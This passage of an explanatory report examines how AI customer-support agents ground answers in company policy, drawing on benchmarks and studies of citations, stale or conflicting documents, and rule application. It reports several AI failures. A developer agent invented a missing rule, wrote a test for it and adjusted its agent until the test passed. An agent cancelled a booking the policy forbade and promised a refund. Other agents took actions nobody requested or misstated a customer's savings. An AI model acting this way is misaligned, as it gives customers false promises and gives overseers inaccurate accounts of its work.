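Every method did worst on RAGBench, whose short answers to questions are the most like customer support. This may be partly because Bouke had to cut off the source text in about a quarter of RAGBench's cases. The judge was also fairly small, with 14 billion parameters. Newer judges may do much better on short quotations. Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash judge whether a quotation supported a claim, given only the claim, the quotation and the question. On 70 cases, it agreed with two human annotators about as closely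 as they agreed with each other.

Checking whether an answer resembles the documents is a poor way to check whether they support it. Hintsanen's software check could pass an invented rule that shared enough words with the documents, and comparing texts by meaning has a related weakness. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, scored answers by how closely their sentences resembled the retrieved passages. For GPT-4, unsupported answers scored higher on average than supported ones, though that result probably rests on only about six unsupported answers. One of them, about cleaning under laptop keys, received a perfect score because its phrasing was so close to the passages, even though it contained unsupported material. The 30-day price match would probably score well on such a test too.

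Even strong models can mistake a passage on the same subject for one that supports the claim. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and changed only the page number, so each pointed to a different page of the same case. Fourteen model configurations judged whether the new page supported the claim. They caught 37 to 61 percent of the altered citations from court opinions and 52 to 83 percent of those from briefs. A few of the new pages may have supported the claim by chance, which would make these rates slightly too low.

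A text search would easily have caught many of the errors that the models missed. Most of the altered citations came with a quotation, and when GPT-5 wrongly accepted a citation of this kind, the quoted words were absent from the page 92 percent of the time. In one case, it accepted a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos as the source of a quotation about reading statements in context, and justified this with a sentence that was not on the page. A company should therefore run the exact match before the entailment test, and not ask a model to do both.

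Stricter instructions led the models to flag more genuine citations as well as more altered ones. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8 percent of the altered citations from court opinions and wrongly flagged 13.1 percent of the genuine ones. A prompt that told it to verify the specific page raised these rates to 73.2 and 19.5 percent.

False alarms matter a lot when most answers are right. If an agent makes 1,000 claims and 20 are wrong, a checker with the first pair of rates would catch 12 of the 20 but also flag about 128 correct claims, so only one flagged claim in twelve would be wrong. With the stricter prompt, it would catch two or three more errors and flag another 63 correct claims. Company rules are usually simpler than case law, so a support desk may get better rates, but it should measure them on its own policies before deciding whether a failed check should block an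 answer.

### Do people check the quotations?

Customers and staff may not catch what the software misses, because people don't check sources very often, at least when little is at stake. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, AAAI 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw answers without citations, and others saw answers with one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions.

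Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though they trusted answers with relevant citations most. They checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8 percent). Checking meant only hovering over the citation number to see the web address, so participants may have read the sources even less often. When they did check random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations.

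People may also overestimate how much they check. Rao and colleagues cite a survey in which 87 percent of researchers said they always verify citations from AI, but 42 percent copied reference entries without checking them.

Making quotations easier to check increases activity, but more activity doesn't necessarily mean that people catch more errors. Xu and colleagues had 26 creative professionals edit scripts on climate themes with an AI assistant that supplied quotations. In one condition, the quotations were plain text with numbered citations. In the other, a coloured underline showed how well each quotation matched its source, and a click opened the document at the right place.

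With the underlines, participants hovered over citations an average of 21 times, up from three, and their trust rose from 4.6 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. They opened source documents an average of 2.6 times, up from 1.8, but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance. Participants looked more often at quotations marked as weak matches, which suggests that the colours directed their attention usefully. Xu and colleagues did not measure how many wrong quotations the participants noticed, so it is unclear whether the greater trust was justified.

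Nguyen and colleagues measured trust and error detection separately and found that the two can move in opposite directions. They gave 63 students two minutes to decide whether each of a series of answers to arithmetic and reading problems was right. Half the answers were wrong, and some students saw highlights that linked facts in the answer to facts in the question.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
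|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers spotted | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights were faster and accepted more of the right answers, but they missed many more of the wrong ones. Results varied widely between students, and highlighted facts are not the same as quoted rules, but the pattern is worrying for a company that shows quotations to reassure its customers. If 950 of 1,000 answers were right, people with these detection rates would accept about 23 of the 50 wrong answers with highlights and 14 without. They would still judge more answers correctly overall with highlights, because most of the answers are right.

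A customer has more reason to read the policy than a student in an experiment does, especially if the answer is a refusal. But the customer with the sale kettle could compare the quotation of rule 4.1 with the shop's website, find that every word matched, and still not know that rule 4.2 excludes her refund.

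## What happens when the documents are incomplete, out of date or contradictory?

A model that follows any of the three instructions treats the text in its input as true, so it passes on any faults in that text to the customer.

The customer with the sale kettle asks the example shop, "Can I get my money back for a kettle I haven't opened?" without mentioning the sale. The search returns rule 4.1, which is about refunds for unopened items, but not rule 4.2, which mentions neither refunds nor unopened items. The agent replies, "Yes, you can return it within 30 days of delivery for a refund," cites rule 4.1 and quotes it in full. The answer is wrong because sale items may only be exchanged, even though rule 4.1 supports it, the citation leads to a current document and the quotation is exact.

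Wording the instructions more strictly would not help. Suppose 200 customers a year ask about refunds for unopened sale items, and the search misses rule 4.2 for 30 percent of them. The agent would promise 60 refunds that the shop doesn't owe, and each promise would comply with all three instructions.

### An exception separated from its rule

Retrieval software splits documents into passages, and a split can separate a rule from its exception. Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, note that policies often state a general rule in one clause and the exception in the next. They built software to find contradictions in collections of policies and tested it on a local government's personnel policies, to which they had added 100 contradictions. GPT-5.1 raised 29 false alarms when it judged pairs of clauses on their own, often because it could not see an exception. Giving it the five clauses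 before and after each one reduced the false alarms to five, but it also found slightly fewer of the real contradictions, 76 instead of 81.

A support agent that receives rule 4.1 alone is in a similar position. Adding "Check for exceptions before you answer" to its prompt won't reveal rule 4.2, because nothing in rule 4.1 indicates that another rule limits it. The agent will check its passages, find no exception and say yes. Adding "Ask whether the item was bought in a sale" would work, but the person writing the prompt would already have to know about this exception.

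A general instruction to look for exceptions is more useful if the agent can search again. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, explains that a single search can fail when the answer depends on several documents that don't resemble each other. Later searches can use what earlier ones found. The shop's agent could look up the order, see that the kettle was a sale item and search for "returns of sale items", which should find rule 4.2. In the Minecraft test, however, extra searches made models more likely to answer questions that the pages did not cover.

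The company can also make the exception easier to find. Sami and colleagues had a model add a sentence before each clause, stating what the clause does and whom it covers. With these sentences, the search's top 20 results included a correct clause for 98 percent of the contradictions in a university's regulations, up from 74 percent, but for only 81 percent of those in the local government's policies, up from 80 percent. For rule 4.2, the sentence might be "Excludes sale items from refunds, even if unopened", which has more in common with the customer's question. It is even simpler to rewrite rule 4.1 to begin "An unopened item, unless bought in a sale, may be returned", so that splitting the document into passages cannot separate the exception from the rule.

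### An old version still in the store

Suppose the shop used to allow 60 days for returns and never removed the old page from its document store. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a company changes a policy period from 30 to 60 days. A customer's question resembles both versions almost equally, so an ordinary search can't distinguish the current one from the old one. If the search retrieves only the old page, the shop's agent will promise 60 days and quote the page accurately.

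If the search returns both the old and new versions of a document, the agent may still use the old one. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that RAG systems gave the outdated value 15 to 40 percent of the time when they had to answer. The paper promotes its own alternative to RAG, so the range deserves some caution.

An instruction to follow the documents can make a model repeat outdated information more often. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 medical, legal, software and platform-policy questions whose official answers had changed. They first asked models the questions without documents, then repeated the ones each model had answered correctly, this time adding a document with the old answer.

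A Qwen model dropped 37 percent of its correct answers and a Llama model dropped 30 percent when the prompt did not tell them to trust the document. The rates rose to 75 and 66 percent when the prompt told them to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, dropped 74 of its 83 correct answers to medical questions.

These figures overstate the danger for questions about a company's private rules, because the model learned no correct answer in training that a wrong document could override. They matter more for pages that restate public facts, such as a summary of consumer law or instructions for resetting a phone. The model may have learned newer information than the page contains, but a documents-only prompt instructs it to ignore that information.

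Telling the agent to use the latest version may not help much, even if the documents have dates. Ahmed and colleagues gave four models the same old guidance but changed the date on which the question was supposedly asked, so that the guidance was valid in one case and superseded in the other. Changing the date alone made little difference to the models' answers. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model switched in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The smaller models improved less.

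A shop that must keep old terms, perhaps because they still cover earlier orders, could therefore write "Applies to orders placed before 1 March 2026" in the passage itself. The agent would also need the order date. If the old terms no longer apply to anyone, removing the page is safer. In the experiment, the new answer was always among the options, but an agent that receives only an expired rule has no current answer to give, so it should hand the customer over to a person.

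Search software can also favour newer documents. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, models abandoned fewer correct answers when the software did this with accurate dates, and the share abandoned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could put the old document first. Tracking how documents replace one another may work better. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites VersionRAG, a system that did this and answered 90 percent of questions correctly, compared with 58 percent for ordinary RAG.

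### Two pages that disagree

If the shop's returns page gives customers 30 days and its help page gives them 14, a documents-only instruction permits either answer. Hintsanen's test included such conflicts, and GPT-4o-mini with an ordinary prompt chose one version every time.

Checking whether the documents support the answer may not catch the problem. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, point out that existing checks may accept a claim if any document supports it. "You have 30 days" would pass because of the returns page, although the help page contradicts it. Their method compares each claim with every document separately. It counts a claim as conflicting if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it, and then calculates:

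conflict score = number of conflicting claims / number of claims

Liu and colleagues tested whether prompts make models more careful. They gave three models conflicting documents on 100 contentious subjects and asked for a short report on each. The table shows the average share of claims that at least one document contradicts. Lower is better, because a careful writer can qualify a claim so that none of the documents contradict it.

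| Prompt | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 nano | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of conflicts | 51.3% | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| Brief advice to hedge and acknowledge conflicts | 50.4% | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| Detailed rules on hedging and conflicts | 50.2% | 51.2% | 55.8% |

Neither prompt helped much, and the detailed one made Qwen3 worse. But the score may miss some of the improvement. If a report attributes opposing views to two sources, the method can count these as two one-sided claims, even though the report as a whole is balanced. Liu and colleagues call the results suggestive.

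*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 309 questions with contradictory passages, most of which a language model had written for the test, and counted how often the answer explicitly pointed out the contradiction. DeepSeek-R1 did best at 44.3 percent, while Claude Opus 4.5 managed 26.9 percent and GPT-4.1 18.5 percent. All 13 models did better on questions whose prompts said how to handle conflicts. The researchers did not assign the instruction at random, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gain.

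Instructions about missing information made a clear difference for only two of the 13 models. Miao and colleagues suggest that a contradiction is easier to act on because both sides are in the input, whereas noticing a gap requires the model to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. But Hintsanen found that one sentence about insufficient evidence almost eliminated unsupported answers. Miao and colleagues' prompts contained about eight requirements on average, which may have competed for the model's attention, and many real support prompts also contain many requirements.

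The two tests of conflict instructions also measured different things. Miao and colleagues gave credit for pointing out the contradiction, while Liu and colleagues scored every claim in a three-paragraph report. A short answer about a returns period is closer to what Miao and colleagues tested, so an instruction to report conflicts is probably worth including. But even the best model missed more than half of the contradictions overall, so a company should not rely on the instruction.

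A separate step that looks for conflicts seems to work better than instructions alone. Liu and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions using web documents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 84.9 percent of the time with an ordinary prompt and 86.8 percent with one that asked it to weigh the evidence carefully. When it was given a list of the conflicts the software had found and asked to answer again, it was right 89.0 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 mini gained only one point. *ConflictRAG* (2026) reports a larger difference on questions with conflicting evidence. Ordinary RAG answered about half of them correctly, while a system that first detected and resolved the conflicts reached about 71 percent with GPT-4o-mini.

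A model can detect that documents conflict without knowing which is right. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because several documents wrongly stated that chewing it was illegal. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) includes a prompt that lets the model use its own knowledge and "prioritize the more reliable information" when a document seems wrong. That is reasonable for public facts, but it would let the model guess the shop's returns period, which a grounding-only prompt is meant to prevent. Only the company can say whether customers have 14 or 30 days, so the agent should report the conflict and pass the question to the company.

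It would be better to find the contradiction before a customer does. Sami and colleagues count two clauses as contradictory if both apply to some situation and no course of action can satisfy both. The local government's policies contained 1,755 clauses, which form about 1.5 million pairs, so the software first narrowed these to 490 likely candidates and then had a model read each in context. GPT-5.1 found 76 of the 100 added contradictions this way. The models found 82 to 94 percent of contradictions within one document, but only 55 to 59 percent of those between documents. Conflicts between documents, like the one between the shop's returns and help pages, are therefore easier to miss.

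The method also found five contradictions that already existed in real policies, three at the University of South Florida and two in the US Defense Department's rules for civilian staff. In one, two university policies require different forms for the same discrimination report. Someone still has to review the results. For example, the shop's rules 4.1 and 4.2 contradict each other about an unopened sale item if read literally, but a person would probably read rule 4.2 as an exception.

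### Rules that nobody wrote down

Staff may follow rules that aren't in any document. Suppose the shop's employees match a competitor's price whenever a customer asks. An agent that follows its grounding-only prompt will find no rule on price matching and hand the customer to an employee, who can then match the price. The prompt works well here because the agent can detect that the documents don't answer the question.

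Suppose the employees also accept returns a few days late. A customer who asks on day 33 will receive a refusal that accurately quotes rule 4.1. No prompt wording could reveal the problem, because the input contains a clear answer and no sign that staff do something else. The instruction "Hand over if no passage states the rule" doesn't apply, since a passage does state one.

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems using company records that omit some rules and contradict one another about others. An AI system plays a developer who must build a support agent for a fictional airline, retailer, telecoms company or bank. It usually receives business records such as handbooks, support transcripts, emails, chat logs and screenshots, rather than a finished policy. In some of the 53 tasks, it can also question a simulated client. Simulated customers then test the finished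 agent.

The researchers know the right policy because they started with complete policies, split them into separate facts and distributed these among the records and the client. In one retail task, about a dozen facts are known only to the client. The records conflict on six more, and according to the client's instructions, "nothing in the package settles which one is current".

The records also contain decisions that the company later replaced. The guidelines for writing the emails ban phrases such as "this supersedes earlier guidance", so a later email just announces a different decision. The developer has to work out from the dates and content which one applies. Models were poor at using dates this way in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment.

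A record can also contain an employee's mistake. In one of the bank's chat logs, an employee reports that a tool for crediting accounts won't allow a second credit, and a colleague replies that it "resets overnight". Many messages later, a pinned reply explains that the tool allows one credit per account in each conversation and then blocks further credits for 14 days. If a support agent's search returned only the colleague's message, the agent could quote it exactly and still give the customer the wrong date.

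The best developer, Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code, built agents that passed 23.9 percent of the customer tests. Agents built with the help of an expert who knew the true policies passed 82.2 percent. Shi and colleagues attribute the largest losses to policies that the developers never read. When the task covered the whole bank, the developers opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files. Most of the gap does not come from faults in the records, and the tasks also tested other skills, such as working with faulty software and keeping to a budget.

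The developers asked the client at most four questions, although the client usually held 20 or more requirements. Every question that Shi and colleagues observed followed a visible problem, such as two records that disagreed or a reference to a missing file. The developers had no reason to ask about a rule that was missing without a trace. On tasks with a client, agents scored an average of 0.16 out of 1 if their developers asked nothing and 0.50 if their developers asked at least four questions. The developers who asked more may also have been more careful in other ways, so the questions may not explain the whole difference.

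One developer searched three times for a missing memo about a minimum deposit, then gave up and submitted its agent. The client would have given it the figure, $2,500, if asked. Another developer couldn't find a slide deck that the records mentioned, so it made up the rule, wrote a test for it and adjusted the agent until the test passed. An invented rule can enter an agent's instructions before the agent serves any customers, and a grounding-only prompt won't stop the agent from repeating it.

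Shi and colleagues designed the gaps and conflicts themselves, so the test doesn't show how common they are in real companies. The test's gaps and conflicts may also be easier to resolve than real ones, because every fact is either in a record or known to the client. In a real company, two managers may disagree about what the rule is. Before telling an agent to use only the documents, a company should ask experienced staff where they depart from the written rules and write down the answers.

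### Finding and correcting the source of an error

A grounding-only prompt has an important advantage when the documents are wrong, because someone can trace the error to its source. If the shop's agent promises 60 days and cites the old returns page, an employee can find that page and remove it. Later answers should be right, since models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100 percent of Ahmed and colleagues' trials. The shop can also search its logs for other conversations that cited the page and contact those customers.

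A policy the agent invents from general knowledge is harder to correct than an error it takes from a document. If the agent makes up a 14-day price match, the shop has no faulty page to remove, and the agent may tell the next customer 7 days. The shop could write a rule on price matching, but that would not stop the agent from guessing about other subjects.

A citation alone does not always let an employee trace the error. In the kettle case, the citation leads to rule 4.1, which is correct. The employee would have to see that the search had missed rule 4.2, so the shop needs to log every passage and order record the agent received. The citation may also point to the wrong passage, as in the experiments where four copied words were enough to move it.

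Someone also has to notice that the answer was wrong. The shop will probably discover a mistaken promise of a refund when the customer tries to claim it, but the customer who asks on day 33 may accept the refusal. To find such cases, the shop could ask experienced staff to read a sample of the agent's refusals and mark those where they would have said yes.

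## Why does an agent with the right rule in front of it still decide a case wrongly?

A customer of the example shop orders a toaster at full price on 28 April and receives it on 2 May. On 30 May she asks whether she can return it, unopened, for a refund. Rule 4.1 gives her 30 days from delivery and only 28 have passed, so she can. But an agent that counts from the order date gets 32 days and tells her that the return period has ended. The agent can cite rule 4.1 and quote it accurately, but the refusal is still an invented policy because the shop has no rule that counts from the order date.

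Nothing is wrong with the documents or the search in this case. Getting from a rule to a ruling takes five steps, and the agent fails at the second or third:

1. Pick the governing rule. This is rule 4.1, because the customer paid full price.
2. Find the customer's facts. She says the toaster is unopened, and the order record gives 2 May as the delivery date.
3. Test each condition. The toaster is unopened, and 30 May is 28 days after 2 May.
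4. Combine the results. Rule 4.1 requires both conditions, and both hold.
5. State the outcome. The customer can return the toaster until 1 June for a refund to her card.

The whole decision fits in one line:

refund due = full price AND unopened AND (date of request − date of delivery ≤ 30 days)

Because every condition has to hold, one wrong date is enough to turn a yes into a no. Small error rates also add up. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each of the five steps right 97 percent of the time decides only 86 percent of cases correctly.

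Grounding-only prompts, citation requirements and quotation requirements affect almost entirely the first step. They make the agent more likely to use the shop's rule instead of a typical retailer's, and they let a reader see which rule it used. Quoting may help slightly with the third step, since the quotation contains the words "of delivery", but the agent still has to work out which date in the order record is the delivery date and do the subtraction. An entailment checker can't catch a mistake there unless it also reads the order record.

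### Agents that receive the right documents

Much of the evidence on the later steps comes from τ-bench and its successors, including τ^τ-Bench. In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao, Shinn and colleagues gave an agent a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records, and had another language model play the customer. They compared the final database with the correct one. They also proposed measuring reliability with pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of k attempts. An agent with an 80 percent chance of success on each attempt at every task would have a pass^4 of only 41 percent (0.8^4).

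*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark in the family, separates finding the rule from applying it. It has 97 support tasks for a fictional bank with 698 policy and product documents. In one, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions mean the agent must cancel it. Among models that had to search for the documents, GPT-5.2 did best, completing 25.5 percent of the tasks. When the researchers put the necessary documents directly into the input, the best result was 39.7 percent, from Claude Opus 4.5. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks had confirmed that those documents and the tools they described were sufficient.

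Better search would therefore have left about 60 percent of the tasks unsolved. These tasks are much harder than the toaster case, since they need 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average. One wrong update fails a task even if everything the agent told the customer was true, so the 60 percent figure doesn't measure how often agents invent policies.

Newer models do better but are still unreliable. Sierra, which maintains the tests, reports in an undated update, *𝜏-knowledge*, that GPT-5.5 completed 37.4 percent of the bank tasks on the first attempt, with search, and 20.6 percent in all four attempts. Some models took the right actions and then added others the customer had not requested, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement.

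Scores are much higher when the policy is short enough to fit in the prompt. Sierra reports that leading models routinely pass 80 percent on the first attempt at the airline, retail and telecoms tasks. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many providers' models, runs the airline tasks continuously and publishes the results in *τ²-Bench: Airline* (2026). On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 was first with 80.0 percent, and dozens of other entries were within six points.

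OpenRouter also describes individual failures at different steps. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, looked up a booking whose record showed a basic economy fare, bought more than 24 hours earlier, without insurance. The airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel this booking, but it did so anyway and promised a $208 refund. In another run it refused the same request. In a different task it correctly downgraded five reservations but told the customer that she had saved $14,965, when she had saved $23,553.

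The scoring would miss many invented policies. It checks the final database and searches the agent's messages only for certain required strings, such as a total. If the policy forbids a cancellation because of the fare, but the agent refuses it because of an invented 48-hour rule, the agent still passes because the database is correctly unchanged. Wrongly refusing a return in a case like the toaster's would fail, because the correct final database would contain that return.

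### Missing facts and missing statements

An agent can also go wrong at the second step by continuing without a fact it needs. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond IVR* with JourneyBench, a set of 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loan applications and telecoms. They compared two ways of giving a model the company's procedure. In one, a single prompt contained all the steps, with their conditions written as if-then statements. In the other, software supplied one step at a time, with only the tools for that step, and used the tool results to choose the next step.

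A conversation scored zero if the agent left out a tool call, added one or made them in the wrong order. Otherwise the score was

number of correct values passed to the tools / number of values expected

When software supplied the steps, GPT-4o's average rose from 0.564 to 0.717. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.437 to 0.649, which is higher than GPT-4o's average with the single prompt. The table shows where the gains came from.

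| Conversation | GPT-4o, one prompt | GPT-4o, step by step | GPT-4o-mini, one prompt | GPT-4o-mini, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.720 | 0.718 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 | 0.326 | 0.816 |
| Customer leaves out information | 0.309 | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0.414 |

When the customer supplied everything and the tools worked, the two designs did equally well. When something was missing, the software stopped the agent, but with the single prompt the models often went on to the next step. They also sometimes copied an example value from a tool's description, so a customer's credit score of 720 became 700.

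The toaster error could happen in the same way. If the courier has not yet reported the delivery, the order date may be the only date in the record, and an agent that needs a date may use it. The models in JourneyBench date from 2024, so the measured size of the effect is out of date, but a company can easily repeat the test by deleting fields from a few order records.

The last step, stating the outcome, has its own requirements in regulated businesses. A bank that wants written confirmation of a disputed payment may have to tell the customer so and where to send it. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such requirements with 120 tasks in six fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare. It checked separately whether the agent achieved the right business result and whether it followed the required process, which covered disclosures, the customer's confirmation and limits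 on misleading promises.

Seven models reached the right result in 69.3 percent of 840 runs, but only 13.8 percent of the runs also passed the process checks. The best model, GLM-5.1, did both in 21.7 percent of its runs, and GPT-5.4 did both in 20.8 percent. In banking, the models reached the right result in 94.3 percent of runs but did both in 5.7 percent.

A language model judged most of the process failures, so a harsh judge could explain these numbers. In the available comparison, however, the judge was more lenient than an expert. The precision and recall that Yu and colleagues report imply that, of the 120 runs the expert reviewed, the expert passed 27 and the judge passed 33. But Yu and colleagues had used those same runs to refine the judge, so it may agree less well with experts on new runs.

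The 13.8 percent doesn't measure how often agents state false rules, because a run fails if the agent leaves out one disclosure, and an omission isn't an invented policy. A promise that the bank will certainly refund the payment could be one. Company rules can require disclosures and forbid such promises, and a test that looks only at the final record, as τ-bench's mostly does, won't detect violations of either kind.

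### Rules with more than one reading

An agent can follow every step carefully and still give an answer the company disputes. Rule 4.1 does not specify whether the toaster must reach the shop within 30 days or the customer only has to send it by then. If she posts it on 30 May and it arrives on 4 June, which is day 33, one agent could approve the refund and another could refuse it, and both could quote the rule accurately.

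*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on such gaps in Amazon's published return policy. For example, one clause accepts items "in unused condition" without defining that phrase for every kind of product. The test combines 40 return requests, each depending on at least one ambiguity, with ten simulated customers to make 400 scenarios. The agent's options include a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement, a refusal and a transfer to a person.

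Four models, GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, all reached the same outcome in 4.2 percent of scenarios. In 13.3 percent, each reached a different one. Much of this variation also appears between runs of a single model. When the researchers repeated some of the scenarios, the rate at which two runs of the same model agreed ranged from 28.6 percent for gpt-oss-120b to 69.5 percent for GPT-4.1. These rates can't be compared directly with the 4.2 percent, because four answers have more chances to differ than two, but they show that a customer could get a different decision by starting a new chat.

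The cases were hard for people too. Two annotators listed the plausible outcomes for ten of the requests without seeing any model's answer, and they disagreed substantially. A human support team can ask a supervisor and remember the decision, but an agent that starts each conversation afresh has no record of it unless the company writes it down.

Giving agents a fixed rule for each ambiguity seems to help. When Borkakoty and colleagues did this, the score for policy adherence rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale. That score measures how well the policy supports what the agent does, so the gain doesn't show how much more often the models would agree. The shop could fix rule 4.1 with a few words, such as "posted within 30 days of delivery".

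Ambiguity also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) identifies 17 points in the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, the second version of the test, where a competent agent could justify more than one action. For example, one airline clause forbids changes to basic economy flights, while another lets any customer change cabin. The policy does not settle whether a customer can upgrade first and then change the flight, but the benchmark counts one of the two answers as an error.

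Such gaps affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1 percent of its attempts at those seven and 64.5 percent of its attempts at the rest. The difference was only about five points for Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3. Cao argues that if the seven tasks were simply harder, the strongest model's score should have dropped the least. The argument is reasonable, but seven tasks is a small sample, and GPT-5's preferred readings may have differed from the official ones by chance. Without the seven tasks, GPT-5's overall score would rise from 60.0 to 64.5 percent, so most of its failures have some other cause.

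Sierra has since released τ³-bench, which includes corrections to the older tasks. According to Cao, the corrections changed all seven affected tasks but left the airline policy unchanged. Two tasks that depend on the same clause about upgrades now have opposite official answers, one allowing the workaround and one refusing it. Adding one sentence to the policy would settle every case. A company that corrects its agent one complaint at a time could end up with similar contradictions.

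The retail policy also had two gaps, but they affected none of the 114 retail tasks because the tools allowed only one interpretation. For example, the policy does not specify whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it, but once the agent has modified an order, the software changes its status and rejects any further changes. The airline policy, by contrast, warns that the software does not check whether a customer is eligible for cancellation or compensation, so the agent has to decide.

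### Checking the conditions before acting

A company can try to improve the later steps by having the agent list each condition, the record that shows whether it holds, and the result. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested something close to this on the 50 airline tasks. In the first method, whenever GPT-5.4 tried to change a record, the proposed change was sent back to it for review with the policy and a checklist. In the second, a separate model received the same material and could block the change and explain what was missing. The third used ToolGuard, a set of code checks that can access the values the agent passes to the tool but not the conversation. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed in all four attempts.

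| Check before a change | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 72% | 48% |
| The agent reviews its own change | 50% | not tested | not tested |
| Code checks on the tool's inputs | 52% | 58% | 44% |
| Separate model with a checklist | 58% | 78% | 60% |

Self-review increased the number of tasks solved by two out of 50, which could be chance. The separate checker increased it by six with GPT-5.4, and in all six the correct response was to refuse. On the 26 tasks in which the customer was entitled to a change, GPT-5.4 succeeded in all four attempts on only five, with or without the checker.

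The code checks made two of the three agents worse by blocking changes the policy allowed. Sonnet's success rate on allowed changes fell from 50.0 to 19.2 percent. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of the airline's 43 requirements depend on something earlier in the conversation or in the records the agent had looked up, such as whether the customer had agreed to the price. Code that receives only the tool's inputs cannot test those requirements.

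None of these checks would have helped the customer with the toaster, because they run when the agent tries to change a record, and an agent that wrongly refuses a refund never calls the refund tool. They also don't stop an agent from promising a refund without issuing one.

A check that runs before every reply can address both errors. *PolicyGuide* (2026), by the same team, describes such a check, based on a chart of the policy's steps and conditions. Before each reply, a second model identifies which step the customer's request has reached and gives the agent its next instruction, while ordinary software records that step. To test whether the chart alone was enough, the researchers also put it in the agent's prompt without the second model. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed in all four attempts.

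| Tasks | Policy only | Chart in the prompt | Chart and second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 46.0% | 48.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail (40) | 57.5% | 35.0% | 72.5% |
| Telecoms (40) | 25.0% | 32.5% | 67.5% |

The chart in the prompt helped little and made the retail results much worse, although it contained the same steps. This agrees with JourneyBench, where older models also did better when software kept track of the procedure. The retail gain from the second model is doubtful because it was less than two points on the full set of 114 retail tasks.

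This method also helped customers who were entitled to a change. The share of these tasks completed successfully in all four attempts rose from 4.2 to 54.9 percent on the full telecoms set and from 19.2 to 34.6 percent on the airline set. Many of the telecoms tasks involve following fixed steps to find a fault, so the larger gain probably comes more from following procedures better than from judging eligibility better.

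### Dates and eligibility in software

For the toaster, the most direct remedy is to have software count the days instead of the model, since software subtracts dates without error. A tool that takes only the order number can read the delivery date itself, return "28 days, eligible until 1 June", and report an error when the record has no delivery date. If the agent has to supply the starting date, it can still enter the wrong one, 28 April, and get 32 days. None of the benchmarks here isolates date errors, so it is unclear how many wrong decisions this would prevent.

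The refund tool can apply the same test and reject any refund that fails it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) did this for the airline, retail and telecoms policies by translating the parts that software can enforce into 45 formal rules and checking every tool call against them. The software took its facts from the company's records and the conversation history, so the agent could not get a call approved by claiming that a condition was met.

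Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, made at least 33 forbidden changes when software did not enforce the rules and none when it did. The design guarantees zero, since the same rules determine which calls the software blocks and which count as forbidden, so the effect on task success is more informative. Average task success was 72.7 percent without enforcement and 70.9 percent when the software told the agent which rule it had broken, a difference that was not statistically significant. It fell to 68.9 percent when the software rejected calls without saying which rule was broken. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also reports that enforcement in τ²-bench improved compliance while preserving task success.

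Some violations remained because not every rule can be written as code. A language model that checked the conversations against the full written policy flagged 9.7 percent of them without enforcement and 6.5 percent with rules and feedback.

A check can also fail because it isn't given the facts it needs. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, added several checks to agents in the airline and retail tasks, but they did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. This was probably because the summary given to the checks left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved her identity, so they rejected valid requests. Reviewing transcripts afterwards was also unreliable. Of the 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change, a language model acting as judge approved at least ten, even when it had the policy, and a stronger judge approved six.

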